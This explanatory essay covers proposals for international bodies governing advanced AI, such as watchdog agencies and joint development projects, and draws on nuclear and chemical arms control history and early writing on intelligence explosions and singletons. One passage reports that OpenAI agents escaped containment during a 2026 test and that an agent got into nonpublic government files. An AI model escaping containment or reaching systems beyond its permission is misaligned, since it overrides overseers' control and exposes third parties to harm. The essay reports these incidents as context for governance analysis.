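# International bodies with authority over AI alone: proposals for a global watchdog agency and an international development project

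## What it means to give up sovereignty over AI and nothing else

Researchers, and more recently the heads of AI companies, have proposed that states give an international body authority over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and keep control of everything else. The proposals differ greatly in how much authority states would give up. Some would create an inspectorate, while others would create a jointly owned laboratory, the only place where anyone could lawfully build the most capable systems. All of them assume that a state can give up final authority over one subject and keep it over the rest.

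### Sovereignty, and two ways of sharing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory", where authority means a right to command and not just the force to compel. Scholars disagree about whether anyone can hold sovereignty in part. The political theorist Alan James thought that a state either has it or lacks it. The encyclopedia entry instead distinguishes how high an authority ranks from how many subjects it covers. Many members of the European Union (EU), for instance, are sovereign over defence but run their currencies and trade policy together with EU authorities under EU law. On that reading, states would still be states if they also governed AI jointly.

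States can share authority in two ways, which people often confuse. Delegation means giving a task or power to an international body that then acts on its own authority. The owners of flats in a building delegate when they hire a manager, who then picks the roofer without asking them. Pooling means deciding together by a vote that can bind those who lose it. The same owners pool authority when they vote to repaint the stairwell and those who voted no still have to pay.

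*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) scored 72 organisations on both and found almost no correlation (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which makes safety and pollution rules for shipping, pools a lot and delegates little. Its members vote by simple majority, and its staff of about 300 mostly does secretarial work for them. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, delegates a lot and pools little. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to court, but the governments make the final decisions by consensus, so each keeps a veto. A government that delegates risks the body pursuing its own agenda, while one that pools risks being outvoted on something it cares about.

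### What the body would govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall the weights once they leave the developer's control. Regulators therefore have a reason to act before or during training, and not only after release.

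Training an AI model takes compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform that many, so developers use thousands of chips, housed in data centres large enough for inspectors to find. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes that binding international rules start somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and apply only to models that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. The capability condition matters because FLOP are becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *International Institutions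 for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

Many proposals also concern future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires a system to do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

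### Two kinds of body

A watchdog agency sets rules for AI developers and checks whether they comply, but builds no AI itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In an international project, several governments own or oversee a body that develops advanced AI. The project is exclusive if its members also ban comparable development anywhere else.

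A watchdog agency and a joint development project can exist side by side. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an agency that would monitor national regulators and a separate project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs. A project need not be exclusive or train its own systems. Ho and colleagues describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could obtain systems from existing companies and pass them on to countries that cannot afford to develop them.

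Neither body amounts to a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as all humankind united under a common political authority. An AI agency would have no say over taxes, courts or borders, and it might cover only some of the world's states. The distinction is less likely to last for a development project, since Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

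### From advice to monopoly

International bodies can hold very different amounts of power, and the clearest way to compare their designs is by which decisions states no longer make alone.

The mildest power is to advise. The body gathers experts to report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The United Nations (UN) already has such a scientific panel for AI. Governments still make every legal decision, but they can no longer settle alone what the official evidence is. On the climate panel even that loss is small, because government representatives approve the key documents line by line.

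A body that sets standards goes further. It might specify which tests a developer must run before releasing a model, and states then put the rules into their own law. States may formally decline, but other states can make it hard to refuse. Ho and colleagues give the example of aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the UN's aviation agency. They also note that many countries follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body, without being full members. Under such a system, a state no longer decides alone what counts as safe enough for the international market.

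Inspection can range from governments reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to an international body reviewing whether national regulators are doing their job, to its inspectors searching for large data centres and entering them. Under this last form, a state shares the decision about who enters its facilities and what it can keep secret from rivals. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive, although they think automated monitoring might examine a large training run without revealing secrets.

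If an international body can license or forbid AI development, whether a country's own developers may build a given system is no longer a purely national decision. A company or defence ministry that wanted to train a model above a certain size would need permission from outside the country, or a treaty would rule the training out altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the second approach and would postpone superintelligence until adequate safety measures exist, potentially for decades. Belfield would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. States delegate their authority if the body's staff make the decisions, and pool it if the members vote. Under a vote, a government could see its leading company refused by the governments of that company's competitors.

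The most far-reaching power such a body could have is a monopoly on development. Under Forethought's proposal, member states would ban all frontier training runs outside the joint project. A member would then no longer decide alone whether to have a frontier programme, what it should build, or who may use the result.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. This is probably because inspectors would only have to establish that nobody else was running a large training job, rather than check that each of many permitted jobs followed the rules. A state could therefore give up more decisions without having to let in more inspectors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager still think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly is more feasible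 than a system that verifies compliance or one that stops the technology from spreading.

### Why states might agree, and why they might not

The case for such a body begins with harm that crosses borders. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) argues that national rules conflict when their effects spill over, and that lawmakers have limited ability or willingness to control what their decisions do abroad. Two incidents in 2026 are examples. During a July test, according to Biometric Update, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal. A review found that it had not accessed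 sensitive personal data, but the Australian government still had to deal with a problem that began with an American company's testing.

A state in that position has full legal authority over AI within its borders but little practical control. The University of Portsmouth's *Sovereignty intergovernmentalism and supranationalism* (2013) makes a similar argument about the EU, whose members give up some legal sovereignty and gain more actual control through the bloc's combined weight. That trade looks good for a country with no frontier developer of its own, but much less obviously so for the United States, which already has leading developers under its own law.

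The leading states are also racing each other on AI, and Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, or that Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. A body that inspected both could in principle provide that confidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of top AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing frontier development.

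The race argument may be weaker than it looks, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work so closely. Slowing American developers therefore slows Chinese ones to some extent, and the United States might be able to regulate on its own without losing its lead. If that is right, the United States does not need a treaty to slow down, but countries further back still have reason to want one because they cannot set the pace themselves.

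Opponents worry first that states will lose control. Hathaway (2008) describes critics of international law who object that it takes authority away from domestic lawmakers, above all when states let international bodies make decisions for them. The US government applies much the same reasoning to AI. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), it opposes giving transnational organisations any authority over AI standards that Russia and China could help to shape.

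The fear that central power will be abused predates AI. Immanuel Kant, writing about world monarchy in the 1790s, warned that a "universal despotism" would end "in the graveyard of freedom". An inspectorate with no AI of its own would be of little use to a despot, but a project holding the world's only superintelligence could be far more useful to one. Forethought tentatively favours an international project but lists concentration and abuse of power among its possible drawbacks, along with bureaucracy and reduced innovation.

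The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that rival states try different policies and copy the ones that work, whereas a single world authority would have few alternatives to learn from. How far this applies to AI depends on the body's powers. An agency that sets minimum standards leaves developers free to compete above them, but an exclusive project removes the competitors whose results might have shown that it had picked a bad method. Many supporters want somewhat slower progress because it leaves time for safety work, but it would also delay the benefits of AI.

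### Where AI stops

All of this assumes that somebody can say which matters are AI matters. Stauffacher offers perhaps the neatest version of the AI-only idea, modelled on banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banking regulation national. Under Stauffacher's proposal, binding rules would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced AI systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Each state would keep control over deployment, content, data and industrial policy.

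Even this short list includes military misuse, which takes the body into defence, the subject that EU members have kept for themselves. Another problem, which Stauffacher concedes, is that the scheme assumes AI infrastructure stays civilian and identifiable. During the hostilities of June 2026, attacks hit large commercial data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that their computing capacity supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. An inspector checking on AI training in such a building would also be entering a military asset and part of several countries' financial infrastructure.

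Nuclear technology was easier to isolate than AI. Governments restricted access to it from the start, as Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* observes, while AI is already part of daily life. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes AI's commercial connections: developers train models on data from the web and data brokers, using cloud infrastructure, and people reach the models through search engines, browsers and app stores. A limit on the size of training runs is a safety rule, but a finance ministry will also see it as a limit on growth, and military leaders will see it as a limit on weapons and intelligence work.

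Hooghe and Marks found that when an organisation covers a broader range of subjects, its members are more willing to delegate authority to it but less willing to pool authority through majority voting. If the pattern holds for AI, governments might accept majority votes in a body they regarded as narrow and technical. They would probably insist on keeping their vetoes once they saw its decisions as economic and defence policy. If the United States and China each held a veto, either could block any ban on its own activities.

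## Nuclear plans and what states accepted, 1946 to the present

Governments first argued over a veto of this kind in 1946, when the United States offered to hand its nuclear industry, and eventually its atomic bombs, to an international authority. States would have kept control of everything else, including their other weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that no other weapon attracted proposals this radical in the 1940s. The offer failed, and a decade later states accepted a much weaker arrangement.

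### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Five consultants to the State Department produced the design. David Lilienthal, who ran the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, contributed much of the thinking. They set out the design in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee had appointed the consultants.

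Barnard and colleagues first considered a treaty that banned atomic weapons and sent inspectors to check compliance, and unanimously rejected it. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve much of the same work. If every country could do that work for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product. The group cited an estimate that one uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of any rank as well as read the instruments. It doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. Worse, a state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself.

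The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that nations give up all dangerous nuclear work. It argued that this was possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium would control the work that depended on it. The report defined an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the kind of uranium used in bombs), and turning that into a weapon.

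A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on all such activities. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. Countries and private companies could do everything else under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and generating electricity from "denatured" fuel. The Authority would denature the fuel by mixing in a substance that made it useless for bombs, then lease it out. The lease would give the Authority the right to inspect the power station. The Authority's own plants would produce power as a by-product, which the consultants expected to supply about half of all nuclear electricity.

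A monopoly would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, then anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager make a similar argument for a monopoly on AI development. The consultants hoped the Authority's monopoly would make large-scale inspection unnecessary except for raw materials. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state to let inspectors in. The consultants thought this intruded on sovereignty little enough to be practical.

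The plan did not rely on the Authority to defend its plants against the country they stood in, and UN guards would be little more than a token. The charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one state seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. A determined government could still get the bomb, but other states would have a warning and a roughly even start. The warning might be short. The American delegate who later presented the plan to the UN estimated that a state could have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

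The weakest part of the scheme, for anyone who wants an authority to stay within its subject, is the line between dangerous and safe. The consultants said that the line would move as science advanced and that the Authority must keep re-examining it. They left open whether the Authority could then move the line on its own or would need approval from the Security Council (the UN body responsible for peace and security) or from individual states. Some of their science also proved wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing does not work in the way the plan needed. The consultants also expected that nobody could reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered the hydrogen bomb, which needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, but the consultants could not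 have known this when they drew the line.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 states that the General Assembly had set up to propose controls. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority and most of its powers, but proposed "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities instead of the ownership the consultants had wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this change as a concession to private industry.

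Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for having or using an atomic bomb, holding or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, deliberately obstructing its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto such penalties. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic matters only: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

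The second contentious point was the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. But one of the Authority's earliest jobs would be to survey the world's uranium, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that they would have to reveal both under the plan before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn midway having given up very little.

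The Americans were taking some risk too. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a capable rival as much as a year out of five. That was still a small disclosure compared with what the Soviet Union would have revealed.

### The Soviet answer, and why the talks failed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of ratifying the treaty. Each government would then pass laws to punish its own violators. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was a scientific adviser to the French delegation at the talks, writes that this first offer amounted to unilateral American disarmament with no outside check. The United States had only about half a dozen bombs at the time.

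The Soviet position softened later in the year. In November, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, according to cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin agreed to call for permanent inspection bodies. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reports that when the Commission voted on 30 December, Gromyko accepted that the inspection bodies could make their own decisions by majority vote.

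By then the two sides were arguing about two different vetoes, one over control and inspection and the other over punishment. A Mexican amendment, recorded by the United Nations (1946), barred governments from using a veto to obstruct control or inspection, and the Soviet Union would accept something close to this. It would delegate some inspection, but it would not pool the decision to enforce by letting the other powers vote to punish it. Ten states voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

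Ownership was the other obstacle. Western diplomats and scientists worked out the plan in detail during 1947. Goldschmidt describes an agency that would have owned all uranium once it was mined and set quotas for each country's mining and nuclear energy production. Gromyko objected in March, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. Whatever his motives, he had a point, because a body that sets energy quotas is making economic policy even if its charter covers only nuclear energy.

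In June 1947 Gromyko proposed a fuller alternative. All nuclear activity would stay in national hands. An International Control Commission with its own staff would regularly inspect mines and plants, check their accounts, weigh and sample their material, and investigate suspected violations. It could recommend action to the Security Council but take none itself. Goldschmidt considered the plan a real concession and very similar to the system that states adopted twenty years later. The Western majority had persuaded itself that nuclear energy was too dangerous to leave in national hands, and rejected the plan. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it was deadlocked.

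Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy could not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where Soviet military and industrial sites were, and keeping those locations secret was one of the Soviet Union's few protections against an atomic attack. Both governments were also half-hearted at best. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up six days before the December vote. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Many officials in Washington believed the American lead would last for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

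Neither power wanted a deal on terms the other might accept, so the failure is weak evidence about whether an Atomic Development Authority would have worked. It is better evidence of how hard it is to start one, because the country in the lead wants inspection before it gives anything up, while the country behind wants the leader to disarm before it admits inspectors.

### The world federalists

Goldschmidt calls the proposed authority an embryo of world government. A popular movement of the time wanted an actual world government, with just enough power to prevent war. The United World Federalists, founded in North Carolina in 1947, called for a federation that would control armaments and leave states every power they did not expressly hand over. Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, it would make laws that bound individuals directly and have courts and police to enforce them. The lawyers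 Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted such a plan clause by clause in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). Their revised UN Charter would have states disarm completely, in stages.

Some critics thought the federation would do too little. A group at the University of Chicago under its chancellor, Robert Hutchins, argued that people would not obey a world authority that policed weapons but ignored injustice. In 1948 the group published a constitution for a full world government. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr objected to the whole idea because governments rest on an existing sense of community and cannot create one by decree. When Albert Einstein publicly supported world government in 1947, four leading Soviet scientists replied that it would serve as a cover for American capitalist expansion.

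Niebuhr's objection seems to me the hardest to answer, but Clark and Sohn's own draft raises another, which is that an authority with a very narrow subject can still need the powers of a government. To disarm states that might resist, their authority needed a standing police force stronger than any remaining national force, and a revenue system to pay for it.

### What states did accept

States eventually kept nuclear industry under national control and agreed to let inspectors check it. President Eisenhower proposed a new agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to see that nobody diverted it to military use. Most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all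 their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five, which also hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, keep their weapons in the meantime. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and members can leave it on three months' notice.

Safeguards start with a declaration. A state reports what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its plants are laid out. Operators then keep accounts much as a warehouse does. For any period, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is

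MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit to count items, weigh and sample material, and check the seals and cameras they left last time. If the amount of material unaccounted for is larger than measurement error can explain, they seek an explanation. The method works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for large plants that handle plutonium in solution. A plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

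Accounting also cannot detect material that a state never declared. The Additional Protocol of 1997 is meant to fill that gap. A state that adopts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. The protocol is in force in more than 140 states, but it is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it.

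If the inspectors find a problem, they report it to the Board of Governors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. The board decides by simple majority whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and no state has a veto, so members pool their authority on that question. But the board can do little about a violation except cut off the agency's assistance, recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's privileges, and refer the case to the Security Council. The five permanent members can veto action there, so the problem Baruch raised remains at the enforcement stage.

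### How the system has performed

Iraq exposed the biggest gap in the inspection system. It had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting. They had missed it mainly because their routine access covered only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared.

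The Security Council then made unrestricted inspection a condition of the ceasefire, and over the next few years inspectors uncovered and dismantled the programme. Their powers were the closest anyone has come to those the Americans imagined in 1946, and they gained them only because Iraq had been defeated in war. Inspectors left in 1998, returned in late 2002, and told the Council in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States, the Council's most powerful member, ignored the findings and invaded with its allies that month. American investigators later confirmed that the inspectors, who this time had the access they needed, had been right.

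North Korea made its first nuclear declaration in 1992, and chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. The Council passed a resolution urging cooperation but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

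In September 2007 Israel, acting on intelligence, bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert that the agency had never heard of. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, after clearing and rebuilding it. They still found traces of uranium, but Syria let them see little more. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board found Syria in violation by 17 votes to 6, with Russia and China opposed. The Security Council took no action. All three parts of the system had failed, and it was the Israeli air strike that stopped the project.

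Iran is the longest test. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear sites in 2002, so detection again came partly from outside. Inspectors investigated, the board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions, which helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept unusually close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. Miles Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, to give other governments time to react.

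The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the International Atomic Energy Agency was reporting that Iran was complying. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept complying at first, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June the agency's board voted that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, partly because it had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and in November 2025 inspectors still could not say where the enriched uranium was.

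Brundage, writing during the bombing, notes that nobody seriously doubted the inspectors' main findings. The governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspections are much better at measuring uranium than at establishing intentions. Inspectors' access had weakened over the years, but the larger failure was political, because one of the agreement's sponsors abandoned it while it was working.

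The 2015 deal also addressed Baruch's veto problem. If one of the parties complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China, which had agreed to give up their veto on this one question, declared the move invalid.

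### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1997 ban on such weapons, has broader legal powers than the IAEA. It has 193 members, and the ban also applies to the great powers. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, and inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). No state has ever requested one, probably because accusing another government so openly is politically damaging and invites retaliation.

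Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which an international operation removed and destroyed. That was a large success, but Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that had been naming those responsible. OPCW members responded the following year by voting to let the organisation identify culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil points out that Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked anything stronger. Detection was incomplete at first but became good enough to assign blame, while enforcement failed.

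The process did not get that far with Russia. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed its own sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council. At Ukraine's request, the organisation's experts analysed samples from the front and found a riot-control gas that the convention bans in warfare, but they had no mandate to identify who had used it.

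## The first proposals for AI, 2001 to 2022

The first proposals for international control of AI came from academics and futurists who worried about systems that did not yet exist. Most of these writers saw nuclear arms control as a model or a warning, and several wanted powers well beyond AI.

### A regulator for dangerous technologies

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that humanity should limit research on genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and intelligent robots, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, replied in 2001 that regulation would work better than giving up the research. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) gives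 a fuller version of his argument.

Hughes agreed with Joy about the danger but thought states would never carry out a ban. The dangerous research also produces medicines and cleaner industry, and a country that stops working on smallpox also stops developing vaccines against someone else's smallpox weapon. He wanted states to set up international agencies that would monitor laboratories and verify compliance. Violations would trigger penalties, from economic sanctions to military force.

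States would have to admit inspectors to military and company laboratories, and national and international authorities would review some scientific papers before publication and cut parts of them. Governments would still do most of the everyday regulating. Hughes's precedents included international copyright and patent agreements, which oblige each government to pursue violators at home or face sanctions. He knew how unwelcome the inspections would be. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added some, partly to protect company secrets and biodefence research.

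AI was the hardest of the three technologies to fit into the scheme. Hughes thought there would be no AI "facility" to inspect, so monitoring would have to extend across the world's computer networks. He suggested that groups already fighting computer viruses could work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for "self-willed" software, but he did not say how they would recognise it.

### Why an AI treaty would be worth more and be harder to check

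Sceptics replied to proposals like this that countries would compete to have the laxest rules, and pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation designing a better one, faster than people can follow.

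Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons. A new nuclear power is a limited threat, because existing ones can deter it and protect their allies. But a country that started an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might end up many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm them safely. A lead of a few months is quite plausible, since the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs over a span of 19 years. An AI accident could also kill everyone, while the benefits of coming first would go mainly to the winner, so each competitor has reason to take more risk than humanity as a whole would want.

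They also thought an AI treaty would be much harder to check than a nuclear one. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and large specialised plants, but AI research, as it looked in 2011, needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country. Punishment might also come too late, since a state that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion could withstand any sanctions. The Security Council failed to stop North Korea in the 13 years between its referral and the country's first bomb test, and an AI violation might leave the Council only months to act.

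Shulman's most original suggestion was to use AI as the inspector. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a machine that could have unlimited access to a state's secrets but be able to report only treaty violations. That would have eased the Soviet worry in 1946 that inspectors would expose military sites. But each side would still have to trust the machine, and a government that suspected its rival of tampering with the software would be no better off.

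Shulman and Armstrong also mention that early AI could give some powers a decisive advantage, which those powers could use to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Other states would then lose authority over AI without having agreed to give it up.

The law professor John McGinnis drew the opposite conclusion from similar difficulties. McGinnis (2010) argued in *Accelerating AI* that competing sovereign states cannot effectively regulate AI, because it brings military advantage and because even a willing government would struggle to stop individuals from doing research. He thought heavy regulation would only empower the worst regimes. He wanted the United States to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that does not harm people, which he hoped would help prevent the unfriendly kind. This plan takes no authority from any state, but it works only if friendly AI is developed first.

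### The singleton and the AI Nanny

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a world without such competition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and who holds which territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and a moral code could too, if everyone followed and enforced it.

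A singleton could settle a few global problems and leave the rest to states in its daily conduct. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice, which guarantees security and otherwise lets them pursue their own aims. But states would no longer be fully sovereign. The singleton could redraw every border even if it chose not to, and governments would keep their powers only as long as it let them.

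An AI agency set up by treaty would normally fall well short of this. Its members could refuse its inspectors or leave, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That freedom protects them if the agency abuses its power, but the agency might also fail to stop a determined state from racing ahead.

Bostrom argued that a singleton could end dangerous arms races and stop one state or small group from using a technological lead against everyone else. His main worry was that nothing could correct a bad one. When an ordinary state fails, people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or invade, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. A singleton would have no states outside it to provide these checks, and surveillance technology might keep it in power permanently. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

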